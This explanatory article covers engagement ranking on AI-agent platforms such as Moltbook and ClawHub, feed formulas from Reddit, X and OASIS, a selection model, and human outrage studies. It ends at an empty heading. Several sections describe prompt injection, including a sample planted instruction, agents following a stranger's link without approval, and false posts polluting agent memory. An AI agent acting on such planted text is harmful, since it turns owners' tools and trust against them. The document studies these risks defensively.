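# Engagement ranking and the spread of adversarial content among AI agents

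## Agent platforms and how their feeds work

Engagement ranking orders posts, tools or messages by the reactions they have received, or by the reactions a model predicts they will receive. Social platforms order much of what people see this way. Software registries often use a simpler kind, popularity ranking, which sorts by counts already collected, such as upvotes or downloads. Until recently, people did most of the reading and voting behind those counts. In 2026, platforms appeared on which AI agents do much of the reading, voting and writing, and their builders borrowed the ranking rules of human platforms. Researchers have long asked whether such rules favour manipulative or unsafe content among people, and the same question now applies to agents and to platforms that people and agents share.

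An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a block of text called its context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and any material it has fetched. It then writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, open a web page or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. Because the context doesn't firmly separate instructions from fetched material, the model can sometimes treat a stranger's post as a command.

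### OpenClaw and its timer

Many of the agents on these platforms run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and keeps notes between conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes its three main parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools, a set of skills, and a heartbeat. A skill is a folder of text, with a main file named SKILL.md, explaining how to do a task. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent to work through a checklist, even if the owner hasn't asked for anything. It goes off every 30 minutes by default (hourly with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's earlier documentation).

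Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, reaches its members through that timer. An agent's owner installs a Moltbook skill, which contains instructions for the agent to add an item to its recurring checklist. The item is to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent then downloads the current version of the file every half-hour and goes through its steps. In early 2026, these were to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post.

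Moltbook's operators can therefore change how most agents on the site behave by editing a file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes within forty days. Posting limits and new checklist steps altered behaviour at once. General advice, such as the encouragement to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became an explicit step. Votes on Moltbook partly depend on what the checklist contained at the time, so vote counts may not reliably show what the agents prefer.

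Owners see little of this. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw hid heartbeat runs from the chat window by default but ran them in the same conversation that the owner uses. A post the agent read overnight could therefore influence its answer the next morning.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a documentation page from November 2026, describes the retirement of the "Heartbeat" feature. Scheduled checks are now ordinary automation jobs, which owners can edit or delete. But by default, setup still creates a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation.

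### Forums, registries and human platforms

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, modelled it on Reddit. Agents write posts in topic forums called submolts, comment on them, and vote them up or down, while people can only watch. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was buying the site. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Moltbook is the largest and best-studied agent-only platform, but there are others. By February 2026, Zhang and colleagues had listed agent-only counterparts of Stack Overflow, LinkedIn, Craigslist and 4chan.

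The site is much quieter than its early publicity suggested. In June 2026 it advertised 2.9 million registered agents, of which human owners had verified about 207,000. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted only 183,565 publicly active accounts from launch to 31 July 2026, which had produced 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments. Activity peaked in the second week. Comments then settled at a fairly steady level while posts kept falling. Most accounts soon went silent. Tens of thousands lasted under two weeks, and only hundreds lasted three months or more.

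*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses a separate archive that already held 3,105,136 posts by 6 May. Comparing the two totals suggests fewer than 2,000 new posts a day between May and July, down from about 31,000 a day over the first hundred days. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in completeness (the archive has only a tenth as many comments), but the direction matches the decline that Di Ciocco and colleagues measured. Their count ends in July, but the forum was still running in late 2026.

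How far Moltbook's agents act on their own is disputed. In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) uses the term "delegated agency" for an arrangement in which an owner writes the files that fix an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent generates posts and replies within them. An owner can also dictate a post word for word, and a person with a short script can post directly through an agent's account. This matters a great deal for claims about what agents prefer, but less for ranking, because a vote or post counts the same whoever is behind it.

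Agents also encounter content in tool registries. The main one for OpenClaw is ClawHub, a public catalogue where agents and their owners can search for skills and install them. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, anyone with a GitHub account that meets a minimum age can upload a skill. Automated scans run on each release, users can report suspicious ones, and moderators can hide them. ClawHub also counts downloads and the stars users give to show approval. The stakes per item are higher than on a forum because a post passes through an agent's context once or a few times, whereas an installed skill stays and the agent consults it for guidance on how to use its tools.

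The remaining setting is the ordinary human platform, such as X or Reddit, where an agent can run an account. Its votes and replies can count toward the same ranking as everyone else's, and readers usually cannot tell which reactions came from software. Most of what researchers know about engagement ranking comes from studies of human users on these platforms.

### The common orderings

A feed is a list that a platform's server returns on request. Four orderings cover most cases.

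A newest-first feed ranks posts only by when they were posted. Because it ignores votes, it is the usual baseline for measuring amplification, which is the extra exposure an item gets under another ranking rule. Exposure is the number of readers the rule shows the item to. A newest-first feed still favors whoever posts most often.

"Top" sorts by accumulated approval, typically upvotes minus downvotes, over a day, a year or all time. Sorting a registry by downloads works the same way, with downloads in place of votes. "Hot" combines votes with age, so a new post with a few votes can overtake an old one with many. The formula sets how quickly old votes come to count for less. Personalised feeds differ from reader to reader. Large human platforms usually predict which items each user will click, like or answer, and rank by that prediction. Moltbook's personalised feed in early 2026 was much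 cruder, and gathered posts from the submolts an agent subscribed to and the accounts it followed.

Registries combine several ways of ranking their listings. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation lists sorting by latest update (the default), recommendation, creation date, downloads, stars and recent trend. OpenClaw earlier wrote that ClawHub tracked stars and downloads to improve "ranking and visibility". A rival catalogue, skills.sh, offers all-time, trending and hot lists. According to its *API Reference*, the hot list compares the past hour with the same hour on the previous day.

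The posts an agent sees depend on which list it requests. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by the security researchers at Zenity Labs, examined Moltbook's instruction files in early 2026 and found three suggested requests: the 15 newest posts from the agent's own feed, the 15 newest on the whole site, and the 10 hottest. Only the last used votes. Every new account started with subscriptions to the same few large submolts, so the first two lists were nearly identical. Cryptocurrency spam filled both, and ordinary posts dropped out of view within minutes, sometimes in less than one.

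The hot list had the opposite fault, because it kept some old posts near the top for too long. Moltbook's public code contains a Reddit-style formula that should lower posts as they age, but Zenity Labs saw some posts hold leading places for more than 17 days and concluded that the live site either ran different code or ran it incorrectly. Agents repeatedly fetched the same ten posts, several of which received between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Comment counts on Moltbook are therefore a poor measure of how many agents were interested in a post. Upvotes did not accumulate in the same way, because a second upvote from the same agent cancelled its first.

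An agent that requests ten posts from a ranked feed gets all ten in its context and does not see the eleventh unless it asks for more. A person skims and scrolls, and may stop after two posts or two hundred. The cut-off can therefore matter more for an agent than for a person.

### Adversarial content

Adversarial content is content made to mislead, manipulate or hijack its reader. Three kinds appear repeatedly in studies of agent platforms, and a single post can combine them.

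- Manipulation applies pressure in place of reasons. An example would be a post announcing that every serious agent has already joined a certain book club and that those who hesitate will be left behind.
- Deception asserts something false. A post might recommend a calendar tool because it passed an independent review, when no review took place.
- Prompt injection places text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A soup recipe might include a line telling any AI that reads it to end its next message with the word "pineapple".

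10a Labs divide Moltbook posts slightly differently, into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. Their malicious class covers technical attacks and scams, such as attempts to steal passwords. Their toxic class covers insults and harassment, much of which isn't meant to steer anyone, so it overlaps only partly with adversarial content as defined here. The manipulative class is hard to define precisely. When experts checked a sample of the automatic labels, they disagreed with the classifier most often about this class, and 10a Labs warn that it may be too broad. Agents on Moltbook constantly talk about loyalty, purpose and autonomy, and it is not always clear when such talk becomes pressure.

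Adversarial content can influence agents even without prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook and seeded it with false claims about software security, finance and academic references, with no hidden instructions. OpenClaw agents read the claims during heartbeat runs and later worked on related tasks for a user. In the condition with the strongest effect, the false claims influenced behaviour in a new session 76% of the time. The tests used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026, and later versions may do better or worse.

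### What changes when the reader is an agent

An agent that reads a bad post can act on it in the same run. Depending on what its owner has allowed, it can open a link, install a skill, edit files or run commands. Zenity Labs tested this on the live site with a harmless link that only logged visits. In less than a week, the link received requests from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The number of agents may differ, because several agents can share an address and one agent can change addresses, but the result leaves little doubt that many agents followed a stranger's link without a person approving it.

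Reactions also come fast. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median time from a post to its first comment was 55 seconds. Agents that wake only every half-hour can respond this quickly as a group because their timers are not synchronized. If 10,000 agents each wake once in 30 minutes at scattered times, five or six wake every second, so some of them see a new post almost at once. Harm can spread, and early votes can accumulate, before a human moderator has seen the post.

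Agents' votes may also be less independent than people's, because thousands of agents may run on the same underlying model, and wording that sways one copy will probably sway many of the others. A thousand upvotes from copies of one model could therefore reflect far fewer separate judgements than a thousand upvotes from people. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* notes that owners choose different models and write different instructions for them. These choices are mostly invisible to researchers, so nobody outside Moltbook can say precisely how strong the effect is there.

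### Three claims

The worry that engagement ranking favours adversarial content combines three claims, and writers often cite evidence for one as though it settled another.

The engagement claim is that adversarial content earns more votes, comments or downloads than comparable harmless content. A fair test must compare reactions per reader, because an item that more agents see will collect more reactions whatever its quality.

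The exposure claim is that the ranking rule shows adversarial content to more readers than a baseline such as newest-first would. Testing it requires ordering the same items both ways. The exposure and engagement claims can each be true without the other. For instance, if manipulative posts attract comments but the rule counts only votes, the engagement claim can hold while the exposure claim fails. Faked votes can produce the opposite result.

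The production claim is that authors, whether people or agents, respond to the extra exposure by making more such content, so its share of all new content rises over time. A steady advantage of this kind is a selection pressure. Supporting this claim requires records over time and some sign that authors copy or learn from what ranked well. A rise in harmful posts is not enough by itself, because engagement ranking may not have caused it. Cryptocurrency spam, for example, filled Moltbook's newest-first lists without needing upvotes.

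## How a ranking rule turns votes into selection

A vote's effect depends on the formula that ranks the feed. This section examines three formulas: Reddit's hot score, which other forums have copied; the weighted sum of predicted reactions that ranks the main feed on X; and the like score in OASIS, a simulator that fills an imitation social platform with AI agents. All three give some posts more exposure than others. A small model from evolutionary theory shows what other conditions must hold for this difference in exposure to change what authors write next.

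### Reddit's hot score

Coderwall, a site where programmers share tips, reproduces Reddit's code. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it amounts to:

score = log10(net votes) + seconds / 45,000

Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes, and "seconds" is the time from a fixed date in December 2005 to the moment of posting. The logarithm adds one point for each tenfold increase in net votes, so 10 votes give 1 point, 100 give 2 and 1,000 give 3. A post also gains one point for every 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) later it is posted. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with one that has 10 and was posted 12.5 hours later, or one that has a single vote and was posted 25 hours later.

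An old post's score doesn't fall as it ages. New posts start from a higher number, and the old one sinks as they arrive.

Because the ranking uses the logarithm of the vote count, going from 1 vote to 10 lifts a post as far as going from 10 to 100, so early votes count for much more than late ones. A comment in Blender's adaptation of the same code (Blender is an open-source graphics project) gives this as the purpose of the logarithm. Lemmy, an open-source forum program, also uses a logarithm, but Lemmy's *About ranking* explains it as a way to limit snowballing, where posts with many votes get seen more and so collect still more. Both descriptions are right, because giving later votes less weight rewards a fast start and also slows the rise of a post that is already far ahead.

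In Coderwall's version, if a post's net votes fall to exactly zero, the code drops the time term and scores the post 0, while any post with a positive total in late 2026 scores around 14,700. One early downvote that cancels a new post's only upvote therefore ranks that post below every positively rated post on the forum, however old. Some other versions keep the time term for posts with zero net votes.

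Forums also differ in how they handle a post's age. According to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009), the Hacker News code raised votes to a power below one and divided the result by age raised to a power above one, so age eventually outweighed any number of votes.

Suppose manipulative posts collect 1.3 times the votes of ordinary ones. Under Reddit's formula, that adds 0.114 points to a post's score, the same as being posted about 85 minutes later. If an agent requests the top ten posts every half hour, a manipulative post near the cut-off can appear in at least two more requests than an otherwise equal post.

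### The weighted sum of predicted actions

On large personalised feeds, a model estimates the probability of every reaction the platform cares about, for each reader and each candidate post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(reply) + w3 × P(report) + ...

Twitter published weights of this kind in April 2023. In January 2026 the company, now called X, released new code that kept the same structure, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. It added the working weights on 13 August 2026. According to Hutchinson (2026), *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, X presented the August release as a way for people to check whether the platform was limiting their reach. The 2023 figures below come from a table by the software vendor PostEverywhere, and the 2026 figures come from Antipov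 (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Share by copied link | not listed | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights in the August code multiply the chance that a viewer will like or report the post, not the counts of likes and reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. Many readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day.

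An example with invented probabilities shows how the weights can favour a provocation. A careful explanation of a tax change has a 10% chance of a like from a certain reader, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.001% chance of a report. With the August weights, it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.002, or about 0.10. An insult aimed at supporters of the change has a 4% chance of a like from the same reader, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.023, or about 0.20. The insult scores about twice as high, despite having less than half the chance of a like and ten times the chance of a report. With the 2023 weights, it would score nearly three times as high, because replies counted for more.

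Votes already cast still matter in a feed ranked by predicted actions, because the prediction uses them. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, explains that reactions in the first few minutes strongly affect who sees a tweet later, and that real-time data come to outweigh the model's other inputs as they accumulate. Early reactions can therefore bring a post more viewers and more reactions, much as early votes do in a feed ranked by vote count.

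Several later steps have the opposite effect. Antipov describes a discount for repeated posts by the same author, a multiplier of 0.75 for accounts the reader doesn't follow, and a boost that can lift a little-seen post by a small account to roughly 15th or 16th place. According to the walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the author discount leaves a second post with 62.5% of its score, a third with 43.75%, and no post with less than 25%. A separate filter applies safety labels. Posts with labels such as "malicious link" can remain visible to the author's followers but drop out of recommendations to strangers.

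The August numbers may already be out of date. In October 2026, Musk announced two further changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

### The OASIS like score

Studies of agents on simulated platforms often use OASIS, so its formula affects what they find. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, set out its core, leaving aside the factors for a post's age and its author's follower count. A language model first turns each post and each user's profile into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The program can then measure how alike two texts are on a scale where 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. The score is:

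score = match to the reader's profile × (1 + average likeness to posts the reader recently liked)

By default, "recently" means the last five likes. If a reader's profile mentions gardening, a post about pruning might match the profile at 0.8 but have a similarity of only 0.3 to the recent likes, so it scores 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. A post about miracle fertiliser might match the profile at 0.7 but have a similarity of 0.8 because the reader has just liked several posts like it. It scores 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 and ranks first. If the reader likes it too, the next fertiliser post scores even higher.

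This part of the formula doesn't use other users' votes. The more content of one type a reader has liked, the larger the advantage that type gains in that reader's feed. An early accident can set the direction of this loop, which also gives attackers a way to influence it. Reddit's formula, by contrast, gives a thousand votes the same value whatever came before them.

### From exposure to production

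None of these formulas contains a term for what authors will write tomorrow. To get from exposure to production, one can treat types of content as competing populations. Time runs in rounds. In each round authors publish, the feed distributes exposure, moderators remove some posts, and authors write the next batch partly in imitation of the last. If x is the share of posts that belong to one type, then:

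next share = x × g / G

Here g is the type's growth factor, the product of its exposure per post, the fraction of its posts that survive moderation, and the rate at which exposure leads to new posts of the same type. G is the average growth factor across all types, weighted by their shares, and it keeps the shares adding up to one. The equation is the round-by-round form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing strategies in a population. A type gains share whenever its g is above the average, even if the total number of posts is falling.

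Selection in this sense requires variation, unequal exposure and retention. Posts must differ in ways that affect reactions, so there would be no selection if every account posted the same slogan. Exposure must also depend on those differences. A newest-first feed mostly removes that dependence, although a type of post can still gain by being posted more often.

Selection also requires retention, meaning that the next round's posts must resemble those that did well in the last one. This can happen because authors copy successful posts or because they learn from their own results. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, describe how people quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. An agent that fetches ten popular posts before writing its own can copy them, since they are in its context as examples.

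In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a small forum where engagement was unequal and there was almost no retention. The agents had personas from Moltbook and ran on several different language models. The feed used a Reddit-style hot score, with comments in place of votes and some random reshuffling. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post on that model and 8.9 on Mistral's Magistral-Small, a ratio of about 1.3.

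But no agent could change its model, and the simulator temporarily barred a model's agents from posting if they had produced too large a share of the posts, so the favoured model could not take over the forum. Its lead in comments shrank slightly over the run. The difference between the models also came from how they wrote, and had nothing specifically to do with manipulation. Still, the experiment makes an advantage of 1.3 for one kind of agent-written content over another look plausible.

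### A worked example

In this example, manipulative posts start at 5% of the total and earn 1.3 times the engagement of ordinary posts. Authors copy both types equally readily per reader reached, and there is no moderation at first. The calculation is easiest with odds, the manipulative share divided by the ordinary share. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053, and each round multiplies them by the growth factor of manipulative posts divided by that of ordinary posts.

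If exposure is proportional to engagement, each round multiplies the odds by 1.3. Ten rounds multiply them by 1.3 to the tenth power, about 13.8, which raises them to 0.73, a manipulative share of 42%. If exposure rises with the square of engagement, each round multiplies the odds by 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. Ten rounds then multiply them by about 190, and the share reaches 91%. The proportional rule takes twenty rounds to reach that share.

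A filter that removes a quarter of manipulative posts in each round, before anyone sees them, multiplies their growth factor by 0.75. Under the proportional rule, the factor becomes 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, which is below 1, so their share slowly shrinks. Under the squared rule, it becomes 1.69 × 0.75, or about 1.27, so their share keeps growing.

| Exposure rule | Growth ratio | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
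|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, no filter | 1.3 | 16% | 42% | 91% |
| Squared, no filter | 1.69 | 42% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Proportional, with filter | 0.975 | 4.4% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Squared, with filter | 1.27 | 15% | 36% | 86% |

To stop the growth, a filter would have to catch 23% of manipulative posts under the proportional rule and 41% under the squared rule, so a filter that is good enough for one feed can be too weak for another.

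If the filter also mistakenly removes 5% of ordinary posts, the ratio under the proportional rule becomes 0.975 / 0.95, or 1.03, and manipulative posts start gaining again, though they reach only 6.4% after ten rounds. A slow filter is less effective than the table shows, because moderators may remove a post after most agents have read it. On Moltbook, the first comment typically arrives within a minute, so most of the harm could occur before a post is removed.

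Real platforms don't publish whether exposure grows in proportion to votes or to their square, and the ranking formula alone doesn't reveal it. A post's score affects its exposure only by determining its position, so the logarithm in Reddit's hot score doesn't necessarily make the advantage of extra votes small. If two posts of the same age, with 130 and 100 votes, compete for the last slot in a request that returns ten posts, the first gets every reader and the second gets none. Averaged over many such contests, with luck affecting the votes, the advantage could be milder than a square or much steeper. It should tend to be steep when a feed has few slots and many candidates, and steeper still when agents read only what one request returns.

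### Assumptions, and what would count against the model

The ratio of 1.3 is an assumption. For people it could be below 1, in which case the model predicts that manipulative posts die out without any filter. In an online experiment with 203 adults, Vijaykumar, in *The clickbait paradox* (2026), found that participants reported being less likely to engage with mock posts written as clickbait. False posts also drew less engagement, though not less sharing. Mock posts in a survey differ from a live feed, and clickbait is only one kind of manipulation, so the result doesn't establish whether the ratio is below 1 for people, let alone for agents.

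The model also assumes that ranking controls exposure. *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector, argues that people mostly reach extreme content because they want it, and cites a finding that only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. If readers arrive through searches, subscriptions or links, authors may still learn to supply what those readers want, but changing the ranking rule would do little to prevent this.

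The model makes other simplifying assumptions. The advantage stays at 1.3 even when manipulative posts fill most of the feed, although readers might tire of them, or a formula like the OASIS like score might show readers more and more of them. The filter catches the same fraction in every round, although authors would presumably learn to evade it. Authors copy what they see at a fixed rate, whereas in game-theoretic models they choose their content strategically. The model also assumes that the population is large enough for luck to average out and that nobody brings in posts from outside. The assumption about outside posts clearly fails for the cryptocurrency spam on Moltbook, which kept arriving whether or not anyone voted for it.

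Even so, the model makes predictions that data could contradict. If manipulative content has a constant advantage, the logarithm of its odds should rise by the same amount each round. A share that climbs to 20% and then stalls would refute the constant advantage, though there might still be some weaker form of selection. A more telling prediction is that growth depends on the ranking rule. If two communities are similar except that one sorts by votes and the other by time, manipulative content should gain share only in the first. Equal growth in both would mean that something other than engagement ranking was responsible. Growth should also stop if a platform switches from votes to newest-first.

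Researchers could also check each link in the model separately. The model fails for a platform where manipulative posts earn no more reactions per reader than comparable ordinary ones. It also fails where authors whose manipulative posts did well keep writing as before and newcomers don't imitate them. In that case the feed might still show readers a lot of bad content, but the supply of posts would not change.

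### Supply and belief

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a general case for looking at supply. Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, treats engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the stock of available messages gradually changes. The article is a commentary that argues for this framing. It doesn't use the replicator equation, but the mechanism is the same, with learning as the form of retention.

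Clementson challenges a debate that has focused on readers. Guess and colleagues (2023) found that changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election altered what they saw but did not measurably change several political attitudes over three months. AdNews' *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) describes a three-month experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users and found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans and found no significant link between using any of four platforms and getting worse at telling true claims from false ones.

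In contrast to these null results, Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users found that turning on the algorithmic feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. The paper *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects that Guess and colleagues' analysis of Facebook's news feed did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm around the election.

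Even if the null results are correct, they do not show that ranking does not affect the supply of posts, mainly because of how the experiments are designed. Researchers assign individual readers to different feeds, but all the readers see posts from the same pool of authors. If years of engagement ranking have made posts across the whole pool more manipulative, both groups are exposed to the change, so comparing them cannot detect it. Authors also would not notice the experiment, and someone who writes for millions has no reason to change style because 15,000 people see a different feed for three months.

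In the selection model, a manipulative post gains share if readers react to it and authors copy it, whether or not anyone believes it. An angry correction of a false claim still counts as a reply, and X's August weights count the probability of a reply ten times as much as the probability of a like.

The null results are still relevant to how much a change in supply would matter. If additional misinformation hardly changes people's beliefs, a feed with more of it is less alarming, and Clementson's argument doesn't remove that objection. The objection is weaker for agents, because they can act on a post immediately, without a lasting change in anything one would call a belief.

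A direct test of the supply claim would assign different ranking rules to whole communities, including their authors, and compare what the authors write over many rounds. This test is much easier to run with agents than with people, because a researcher can start twenty copies of the same agent community and change only the sort order.

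## What engagement ranking amplifies among people

A feed full of angry posts could reflect what people like to share, what the ranking algorithm adds, or both. Studies of sharing help show whether people engage more with such posts, and studies that compare two orderings of the same person's feed help show whether ranking exposes people to more of them. Hardly any of these studies measure adversarial content directly. Researchers have mostly measured anger, hostility toward political opponents and links to unreliable sources, which only partly overlap with manipulation and deception.

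### What people share

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It counted words from two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words, and classed words that appear in both, such as "hate", as "moral-emotional". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% more on same-sex marriage and 24% more on climate change. Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker effects, and on some topics none.

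Negativity alone doesn't explain the pattern. On same-sex marriage, where most tweets at the time were positive, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Tweets with sad language were shared less on all three topics. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional tweets spread more among people on the tweeter's political side than to people on the other side.

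Hostility toward opponents seems to drive engagement more than emotional language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that emotional language had a much weaker effect. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024. Hostility was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties, but expressions of solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive just after that side's leadership came under threat.

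### The X, Y and Z test

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned whether such correlations mean much. They reran the 2017 analysis on the original data and got the same result, then repeated it on six other collections, 380,471 tweets in all, about subjects such as COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six, and fewer in the #MeToo tweets. The effect in the COVID-19 tweets disappeared when they added the original study's control variables, such as the author's follower count.

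Burton and colleagues also invented a deliberately absurd rival theory, in which the letters X, Y and Z make tweets contagious. The number of these letters in a tweet predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words alone. The letters are not a plausible cause of retweets, so something else about those tweets must be responsible, and the same could be true of moral-emotional words. The researchers could also find a positive effect of moral-emotional words, a negative one or none, depending on the collection and on defensible choices about which control variables to include and how to handle extremely popular tweets.

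The original team replied with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the study on 849,266 messages with a preregistered analysis plan and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies by five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated a 12% increase per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The effect also appeared when they used the language model GPT-3.5 instead of dictionaries to identify moral-emotional content.

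This shows that the pattern recurs, at a little over half its original size. It doesn't show whether the words cause the sharing, because the evidence is still correlational. Experiments are better evidence of cause, and those in Brady and Van Bavel (2025), *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, pointed to a causal effect. But they measured people's intentions to share, and people may behave differently on a live feed.

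At 12% to 15% each, two extra moral-emotional words would bring a post 25% to 32% more shares. That is close to the ratio of 1.3 in the worked example above, but the figures are an imperfect estimate of that ratio. A post can contain the word "hate" without manipulating anyone. The figures also describe total retweets, with the author's follower count as a rough control, and not retweets per reader, so some of the apparent appeal of moral-emotional words may come from the algorithm showing those posts to more people.

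### Outrage and false news

The studies of sharing that come closest to adversarial content are about misinformation. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) combined eight studies of American Facebook and Twitter data, including more than a million Facebook links, with two experiments on 1,475 people. Links from misinformation sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Outrage increased the sharing of misinformation at least as much as the sharing of trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first when it provoked outrage.

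Outrage helps both true and false stories spread, and false ones benefit more mainly because they provoke more outrage. A ranking rule that rewards outrage would therefore favour misinformation even if it took no account of accuracy. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an algorithm may promote an article even if users are outraged by the misinformation in it.

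*Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of over a million posts linking to Change.org petitions, in which outrage helped petitions spread but didn't always get people to sign them. A platform that counts shares would have ranked the widely shared petitions highly whether or not people signed them.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

None of these studies isolates the algorithm's effect, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ordering. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by comparing two versions of each person's feed.

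In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users who visited the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised feed while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the roughly twenty tweets in random order, recording which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility toward the other side, and how it changed their view of each side.

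The table gives the main differences between the engagement feed and the newest-first feed, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, in this case within the newest-first feed. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about two-thirds of the tweets in the newest-first feed.

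| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Sadness and anxiety in the tweets also rose, by 0.22 and 0.23. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers tested 26 outcomes under a preregistered plan, and the significant results held after a strict correction for running so many tests. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets' content instead of the participants.

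An old defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want, barely holds for tweets in general and fails for political tweets (last row of the table). For political tweets, participants wanted the algorithm's choices less than the latest posts from accounts they followed. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Evidently, what people respond to differs from what they say they want, at least for politics. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, also found that participants clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content they thought a feed should prioritise.

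This is good evidence for the exposure claim about angry and hostile tweets, but it covers only two weeks on one platform, and participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit may also understate the algorithm's total effect, because years of ranking had already influenced whom participants followed and so what their newest-first feeds contained.

### A feed built from stated preferences

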